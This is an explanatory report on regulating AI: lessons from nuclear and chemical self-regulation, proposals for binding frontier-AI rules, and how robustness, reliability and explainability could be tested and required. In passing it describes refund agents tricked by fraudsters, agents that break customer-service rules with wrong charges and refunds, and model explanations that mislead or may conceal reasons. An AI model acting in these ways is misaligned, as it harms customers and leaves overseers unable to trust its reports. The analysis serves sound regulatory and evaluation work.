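US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with a large part in the improvement that followed. The title refers to the fact that a serious accident at one plant would hurt all the operators.

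INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways. It had fewer member companies, and government regulation of the power industry reduced competition between them, so an operator had less to gain by cutting corners. INPO inspected its members instead of relying on their own reports. It also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of an operator to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

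The evidence that INPO succeeded is less exact than the evidence against Responsible Care, because interviews cannot separate INPO's influence from that of other changes after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the meltdown also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement. POGO's list of unfinished repairs suggests that the system still had large gaps seventeen years later.

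Because the two industries differed in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most. King later looked at self-regulation more broadly, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also need clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. Self-regulation produced no visible benefit in the chemical industry, where it lacked checks and sanctions, but it probably helped in the nuclear industry, where a regulator backed it. The claim that self-regulation fails is therefore too broad.

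Frontier AI shares features with both the nuclear power and chemical industries. Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would damage the rest. But they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 gives them outside auditors, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked in its early years, but no regulator that can shut anything down.

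### Who wants binding rules

Until 2026, Anthropic argued mainly for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei thought stricter rules would be premature because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and legislators might impose useless paperwork while missing the real risks.

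He changed his position in June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a frontier model could be in computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he calls for "more serious and binding regulation" modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Models above a certain level of computing power would undergo compulsory third-party tests for four risks:

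- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

He has since expanded his demands, and on 30 November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these voluntarily.

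OpenAI has moved in the same direction on testing. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory rules that would cover testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before a model's release, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The two companies agree on many of the basic measures, though Amodei's speed limits go well beyond them.

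Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, added his support on 4 December in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which sets out seven steps for the new Congress to begin in January. One step would require safety testing, government oversight and reports of serious incidents for powerful models, and another would create a central federal body for AI policy (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). Gates also proposes restricting the release of very powerful models whose safeguards users can remove, according to the Chinese news report *比尔·盖茨致信美国国会* (凤凰网, 2026).

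Others would rather rely on the courts. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That would make cutting corners more expensive without a regulator having to write detailed rules, but developers would pay only after someone had been hurt.

Duball reports that the Trump administration is keeping to self-regulation. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. When Amodei first called for binding tests in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

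## Robustness and reliability as requirements that can be tested

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to require tests of powerful models. An inspector would need a procedure that produces a score and a rule for which scores pass. Many procedures exist for testing robustness and reliability, but there are few rules for what counts as passing.

An online shop might have to choose between two AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, to handle its refunds. The first is reliable but not robust, because it makes a mistake with only one ordinary customer in 10,000 but will refund anything to a fraudster who finds the right wording. The second breaks down on one request in ten and passes the customer to a human, so it is unreliable, but it is robust against attack because no fraudster can trick it into paying. If the shop tested both agents only on ordinary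 customers, it would choose the first and could lose a lot of money to fraud.

Reliability is average performance in normal use, so a rare failure hardly affects it. An attacker looks for the rare failure and exploits it repeatedly, so robustness against attack depends on the worst case. Accidental changes, such as poor lighting or an oddly phrased request, also test robustness.

A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) follows a quality model in which robustness is part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also treats robustness as part of reliability, but leaves out deliberate attacks. A developer could therefore advertise a high reliability score for a system that has not been tested against such attacks.

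### A guarantee for image classifiers

The most exact definition of robustness applies to classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A classifier is locally robust at an input, within a distance r, if it gives the same answer for every input closer than r. For pictures, the usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A tester can't establish local robustness by trying a million altered pictures, because far more than a million lie within distance r of the original.

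Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The original classifier labels all the noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can alter a picture without changing this vote. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p_A on a noisy copy, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every picture within the distance

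R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

With only two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the winning label has a 90% share, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach that distance by changing one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. Any change smaller than R is certain to leave the answer unchanged. With a 99% share, R would rise to 1.16.

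The proof covers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Moving the picture by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. The winner keeps its majority if its share stays above one half, which is true whenever d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof doesn't depend on how the original classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size. In practice testers have to estimate the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so they can certify the distance only with high probability.

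The noise makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a large photo collection on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Certified distance | Photos classified correctly, with a guarantee up to this distance | Photos classified correctly when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
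| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A regulator could easily turn a table like this into a performance threshold, for instance at least 60% at a distance of 0.5. Justifying the choice of 0.5 would be harder. A street in fog can differ from the same street in sunshine by far more than any distance in the table, and a self-driving car has to cope with both.

### When the output is text or action

The guarantee does not carry over to a chatbot or an agent, partly because sentences have no natural distance between them. "Cancel my order" and "don't cancel my order" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word but mean the same thing. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that researchers have defined a safe distance, based on word substitutions, for programs that classify text. But those programs choose from a short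 list of labels, while a chatbot can answer a question well in many ways, so its output does not have to stay the same, and a vote among its answers may have no winner.

Agents are harder to test because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical tests of whole sequences of actions only when the range of possible outputs is small enough. An agent that writes software and browses the web has far too many possible outputs for such tests.

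To measure how often attacks succeed, testers choose something the system must never do, such as changing a booking without checking who is asking, and have people or programs try to make it do so. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work.

A failed attack on a classifier is weaker evidence of robustness than a guarantee. According to Cohen and colleagues, it shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. An attack success rate of 1% could mean that the system is strong or that the testers were not very good.

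Even a true rate of 1% is worse than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, since (0.99)^100 is about 0.37. With 300 attempts, the probability is 95%. To keep that probability below 5% over 100 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of a single attempt to about 1 in 2,000.

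Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps varying a hopeless idea will succeed less often. A developer can also close an account after ten suspicious requests. A limit on attack success therefore means little unless the standard also states how many attempts the attacker gets, how skilled the attacker is, and whether the developer's other defences are switched on.

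### Counting ordinary failures

The failure rate in ordinary use is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. It is simple to calculate but easy to misread, especially when there are no failures.

A system with a true failure rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of getting through n independent trials without failing. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who sees no failures can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline value of p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this value is close to 3/n when p is small, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, a tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, and after a thousand, that it is probably below 0.3%.

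Utah is now loosening its oversight of an AI system after similar numbers of cases. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the system recommends a topical medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some of the state's rules for twelve months, provided the company follows the safety measures it proposed. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

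According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a doctor reviews each recommendation for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, doctors review prescriptions only after the system has issued them, and the checks become lighter still after that. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, instead reports that the second stage ends at the 500th patient.

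If the doctors find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a doctor saw it. A single error among the first 100 would raise the upper limit to about 4.7%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 167. These error rates may be acceptable for an acne cream, since most mistakes would do little harm and a doctor could correct them, but they would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

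These limits also assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the doctors notice every mistake. If the first 100 patients include few people with dark skin, for instance, an error-free record is weak evidence of how the system will treat them. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. With no errors, 10,000 cases would lower the limit to 0.03%, but the limit can't be calculated without knowing the number of errors.

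Utah has set explicit pass marks for another prescribing pilot, run by a company called Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the pass mark is agreement with the AI more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the pass mark rises to more than 99%. Legion then moves to monthly random samples.

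A regulator backs these performance thresholds, but how much a pass shows about the true rate of disagreement depends on the sample size. Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, an observed rate of 1.6%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, well above the 2% limit that the pass mark seems to set. In the second stage, Legion could pass with nine disagreements in 1,000, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%.

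Doctors disagree with one another, so an AI that agrees with a doctor may still be wrong. If two doctors agreed on the same patients only 95% of the time, requiring an AI to agree with its reviewer 98% of the time would mostly measure how closely it copied that reviewer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore calls for companies to publish the rate of disagreement between AI and human reviewers next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans. It also calls for them to publish the results that allowed them to move to each new phase.

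### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Unlike a prescribing system, which handles one narrow job, general-purpose agents do many different jobs, often in many steps, and may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Most benchmarks don't measure this inconsistency because they report the result of a single run.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and bookings. The researchers had the agents attempt each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data.

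The researchers scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds, and averaged the scores over all tasks. Over five runs of a task, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if it fails every time, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of success. The researchers deliberately keep the two measures separate because people can plan around a system that always fails at the same tasks.

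Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it, and many did worse when researchers rephrased an instruction, though they handled broken tools well. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task.

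Recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately than earlier ones, and they broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The researchers tested only one agent design on each of two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole technology. They also used another AI model to decide whether the agents had broken the rules. Even so, the finding that accuracy and consistency can change independently is a good reason for a standard to measure both.

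The difference matters most for tasks that an agent can do about half the time. In five independent tries, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. A programmer who can check the results and keep the best one may find this agent very useful, but a bank that lets it make payments unattended would not. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

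Longer tasks widen the gap. As a rough model, if an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work and completes eight-hour tasks half the time, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 73 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the drop may be less steep, but a headline result on eight-hour tasks is still weak evidence of what the agent can do reliably.

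Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They suggest an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal use. They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

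### What the technical standards ask for

The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys existing assessment methods. In the second part, ISO/IEC (2023) explains how to choose and use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. According to its ISO/IEC entry, the third part, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft, though national bodies have finished voting on it.

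Under the draft of the third part, a developer has to describe the conditions in which the system will operate and the disturbances it should withstand. A speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany might have to cope with background noise, and its developer might also want to know how it handles Austrian German. The developer measures performance with and without each disturbance. If the drop is smaller than a threshold, the system counts as robust to that disturbance.

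The ISO/IEC draft lets the developer set the pass threshold, but requires the developer to fix it before the assessment and justify it in writing. This at least prevents anyone from changing the threshold after seeing the results. Because the draft gives no numbers for the threshold, one company could accept a 2% loss of accuracy and another a 20% loss, and both could follow the standard. For some of its methods, the draft recommends using the results only to compare models, not to judge a single model.

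Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or support medical decisions. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it provides no metrics or acceptable limits. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can give companies a presumption of conformity once the Commission has reviewed and published them.

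The European standards on accuracy and robustness are late; the original deadline was April 2025. In May 2025 the European committee planned a single document covering both. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which lists the committee's work as of July 2026, includes parts of its trustworthiness series on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a new project on robustness, and DIN gives the same date for one on accuracy. The accuracy document is to contain requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so a single numerical pass mark is unlikely.

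A separate European draft on cybersecurity, described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, covers deliberate attacks. A developer may therefore need one document for robustness to accidents and another for robustness to attackers. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to robustness to help companies until the European standards arrive.

The American approach is similar. Tamponi and colleagues describe a NIST programme that develops metrics and methods for testing robustness and performance in language, vision and robotics. NIST's risk framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

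### Whether measurement is mature enough for thresholds

The numbers may be missing because nobody yet knows how to choose them. According to the AI Act itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. Without them, a legal threshold could reward companies for doing well on a bad test, and the test may be hard to change later.

The benchmarks give some support to this worry. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answer keys. The agents scored considerably higher without the faulty tasks. If a regulator had required 80% on the original version, even a perfect agent might have failed. Tamponi and colleagues add that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

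They also argue that the right test depends on the use. They compare two systems that use similar neural networks to look for disease in medical images. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against several kinds of deliberate manipulation. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how much performance fell, but a 5% drop would mean something different in each case.

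This argument is convincing against a single robustness score for all AI, but much less convincing against thresholds for a particular use. Tamponi and colleagues themselves want detailed standards for each field under a set of common principles. To set pass marks for prescriptions, Utah needed a defined task, a doctor to judge the answers and enough cases, but not a general science of AI evaluation.

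Other industries set far stricter limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Engineers can work with such a target because they understand how aircraft parts fail and can calculate what happens when several fail together. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. For AI, a regulator can therefore enforce only limits that testing can check, such as one failure in a thousand, and even a clean test record can't show that a disaster is a one-in-a-billion event.

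A standard can also specify how testers decide whether a system passes before everyone agrees on the ideal benchmark. Suppose it requires 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases. An agent that completes 299 randomly chosen cases without a failure meets that requirement. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail this test almost four times out of five. A test with 3,000 cases and up to 20 permitted failures gives the same confidence, and the same agent would pass it more than nine times out of ten. Running 3,000 cases is often practical for software, but takes much longer for a system that treats patients.

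The standard would also have to limit retakes, and someone other than the developer should choose new test cases each time. Neither rule depends on a scientific breakthrough. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If its developer can run the test 14 times with fresh cases and report only the best result, the chance rises to about a half. Developers could also tune an agent to test cases they already know.

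The objection is much stronger for attacks on general-purpose models. An ordinary failure rate stays roughly constant while the system and its users don't change, but an attack success rate can rise suddenly when somebody discovers a new method. For now, a threshold can only describe the result of a particular test, for example that a named team with a month of access succeeded in no more than two of 500 attempts. That result goes out of date as attackers improve, so a standard that uses such a threshold also needs an expiry date and a duty to test again.

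## Explainability as a requirement

Explainability concerns the reasons for a system's outputs. A bank can test how often its lending model makes mistakes, but a customer who is refused a loan can't learn why from the error rate. In TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025) ties the concept to "a given human audience", so whether a system is explainable depends on the audience.

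Interpretability, unlike explainability, means understanding the mechanism inside a model, such as which internal signals carry information about income. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as what data its developer used and how often it fails. A bank could be very transparent by publishing every number in its model and still be unable to explain any of its loan refusals.

Standards bodies use the term "explainability" differently. ISO/IEC admits that the field's terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" to cover all the related concepts. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft IEEE standard that treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can follow.

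### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the bank refuses a loan because its model gave the applicant a low score. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her details right and what she could change before applying again, and a short, truthful letter would be enough to tell her.

An auditor checking for discrimination can learn almost nothing from one applicant's letter. She needs to see how the model treats thousands of applicants, and whether two people who differ only in sex or ethnicity get different scores. An engineer may be looking for a fault, such as the model treating a blank debt field as an enormous debt. Finding it takes logs and access to the model, which would be useless to the applicant. A standard therefore has to name the audience before it can define a good explanation.

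### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the responsibility for an output among the inputs. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The applicant has low income and high debt, so she scores 45.

| | Typical debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | 70 | 65 |
| Low income | 60 | 45 |

In its simplest form, a popular method called SHAP starts with a typical applicant, who scores 70, and switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values. The effect of each switch depends on the order. Switching income first lowers the score by 10 points (70 to 60), but switching it after debt lowers the score by 20 (65 to 45). SHAP averages the two, so income gets −15. Debt gets −10, the average of −5 and −15. Together they add up to −25, the difference between the typical applicant's 70 and the real applicant's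 45.

If the applicant brought her debt down to the typical level, her score would rise to 60 and the bank would lend. But she might conclude that this would add only 10 points and leave her at 55, still too low. The 10 points are calculated correctly, but they don't measure how much her score would rise if she reduced her debt.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up as they do here, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how the model will behave. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question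 first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better. Answering the applicant's question takes only one extra run, with a lower debt.

A faithful attribution gives large contributions only to the inputs the model relied on. For image classifiers, the attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a model until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures, the model did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a properly trained model. If a method produces the same map for both models, the map cannot show what the properly trained one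 learned.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a check in which researchers compared a trained model with one whose parameters were random. Another check compared models trained on real labels with models trained on random ones. Only two of the explanation methods fully passed both checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the model had learned from real or random labels. Either map would have looked sensible to a viewer because it traced the shape of the digit.

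But the results of these checks depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit and another the shape, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original checks, passed the new ones. Nobody knows the correct map for ordinary pictures. A standard that required "a validated attribution method" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the validation task.

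### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the decision, for example, "If your debt had been £4,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." To find one, a program changes inputs and reruns the model until it finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. The explanation is valid if the change does reverse the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would. Anyone who can run the model can test validity directly.

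Language models can also write such explanations themselves, without the search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three simplified datasets. In one, the model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a person's details so that its prediction would flip, and checked the altered case in a new session.

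On the income data, 97.14% of these explanations were valid on average. But most of the changes were far larger than necessary, and across all three datasets only 2.89% were the smallest possible. When OpenAI's o3 model had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it gave an answer that was valid but useless to a homeowner: the biggest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

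When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income data fell to 36.30%, meaning nearly two-thirds of the explanations were false. A borrower who trusted one might spend a year paying off the stated amount and be refused again. Random variation in the answers does not seem to be the cause, since for one model, 91.4% of the failed explanations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

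Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from two families on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of explanations that flipped the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between general ability and performance on this kind of task, but they compared models from different makers and also measured whether the change to the text was the smallest possible.

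Kalyvas and colleagues also found that telling a model to identify the key evidence before editing the text made its edits smaller and a closer match to the words that people had marked as important. But those edits flipped the model's answer less often. If a standard had inspectors grade explanations by how reasonable they looked, developers would have a reason to make them less faithful.

### Interpretability of internal representations

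Inside a neural network, each input becomes long lists of numbers called activations. An engineer who suspects that the lending model uses applicants' sex can record the activations for many men and women, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, information about applicants' sex is present in the model.

The model may still not use this information, just as a loan officer may see an applicant's sex on a form and ignore it. To check, the engineer removes the pattern from the activations and runs the same applications again. If the decisions change in the way she predicted, she has good evidence that the pattern influenced them. If nothing changes, the model either doesn't use the information or has a second copy elsewhere. Removing another pattern of the same size is a useful comparison, because any damage to a network can change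 its output. With a faithful account of the mechanism, the engineer could predict the results of such interventions, including new ones. ISO/IEC lists ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes, among its methods.

Examining a model's internals could in principle expose reasons that no test question would bring out. Outsiders have the necessary access for open-weight models but usually not for others. The method also explains only particular patterns, not a whole model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that some AI systems were opaque even to their developers, and a regulator still cannot demand a complete account of how a frontier model reaches its answers.

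### A model's written reasoning

Language models can write out reasons for an answer in ordinary sentences, before or after giving it, but those reasons may not reflect what produced the answer.

One way to test a model's explanation is to edit it. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts such a test from earlier work. The model answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text, then makes the smallest edit to the explanation that would support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the original question with the edited text. The explanation passes if the answer switches as intended. Passing shows that the model follows the explanation it is given, but not that those reasons led to its original answer.

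Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to what people want from an explanation. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of real cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, five other models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed from the first in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

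The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A perfect explanation would score 100%, a useless one 0%, and a misleading one less than zero.

All 18 models scored above zero on average, between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider cannot get from their answers alone.

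For about 5% to 15% of the pairs, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The rate was around 7% among the more capable models. If that rate carried over to lending, a bank that sent 100,000 refusals would mislead about 7,000 people.

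Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation can fix. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that their score is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models in their study also had no obvious incentive to misreport, so it is unclear whether the result holds for models that conceal their reasons.

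### What existing texts require

Most of the existing texts contain many more duties to document than duties to explain. Documenting a system means recording facts about it and giving them to someone, whereas explaining means giving a particular person the reasons for a particular output.

ISO/IEC published TS 6254 in September 2025. It sorts explanation methods by type and gives guidance on which ones suit which audience, from developers to people affected by decisions. It sets no minimum level of explainability. An ISO/IEC draft from earlier that year includes warnings about over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion" in its section headings.

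IEEE 7001, finished in 2021, is stricter in form. It sets five levels of transparency for each type of audience, as IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes. Winfield and colleagues list five audiences in the draft: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can tell users what it would do in a situation they describe. For accident investigators, the levels rise from a simple recorder to a log of the reasons behind the robot's main decisions.

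Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for one audience, so a robot with a suitable manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to publish the level for each audience. The draft requires information to be honest, but assessors check whether a feature is demonstrably present. A robot could have a working "why" button that gives false answers, and the draft has no faithfulness test to catch it.

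The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of duty and puts them on different companies. The documentation duty falls on the developer of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and known risks. The developer must also design the system so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output. Information about the system's ability to explain that output is required only "where applicable".

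The duty to explain falls on the deployer, in this case the bank. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but not critical infrastructure. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the list includes credit scoring. Other laws can create exceptions. The article sets no test of faithfulness, though a court might well decide that a false explanation is not meaningful.

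The right to an explanation took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the developer's documentation duty do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A bank could argue that no lending model is legally high-risk before then. If a court disagreed, the bank would have to explain decisions before its supplier had to give it the necessary information.

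Separate transparency rules have applied since August. Companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must label deepfakes (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). A chatbot can meet these rules without explaining its answers.

### Whether explanation should be mandatory

Good average performance does not help a person whose case the system got wrong. If the bank refused the applicant because it had mixed up her record with someone else's, she needs to know which facts counted against her before she can correct them. Winfield and colleagues add that investigators need transparency to find out why a system failed, and that nobody can be held accountable without it. Explanations can also reveal that a model is right for a bad reason. A lending model might predict past defaults well by relying on which branch took the application, and then fail when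 the bank closes that branch.

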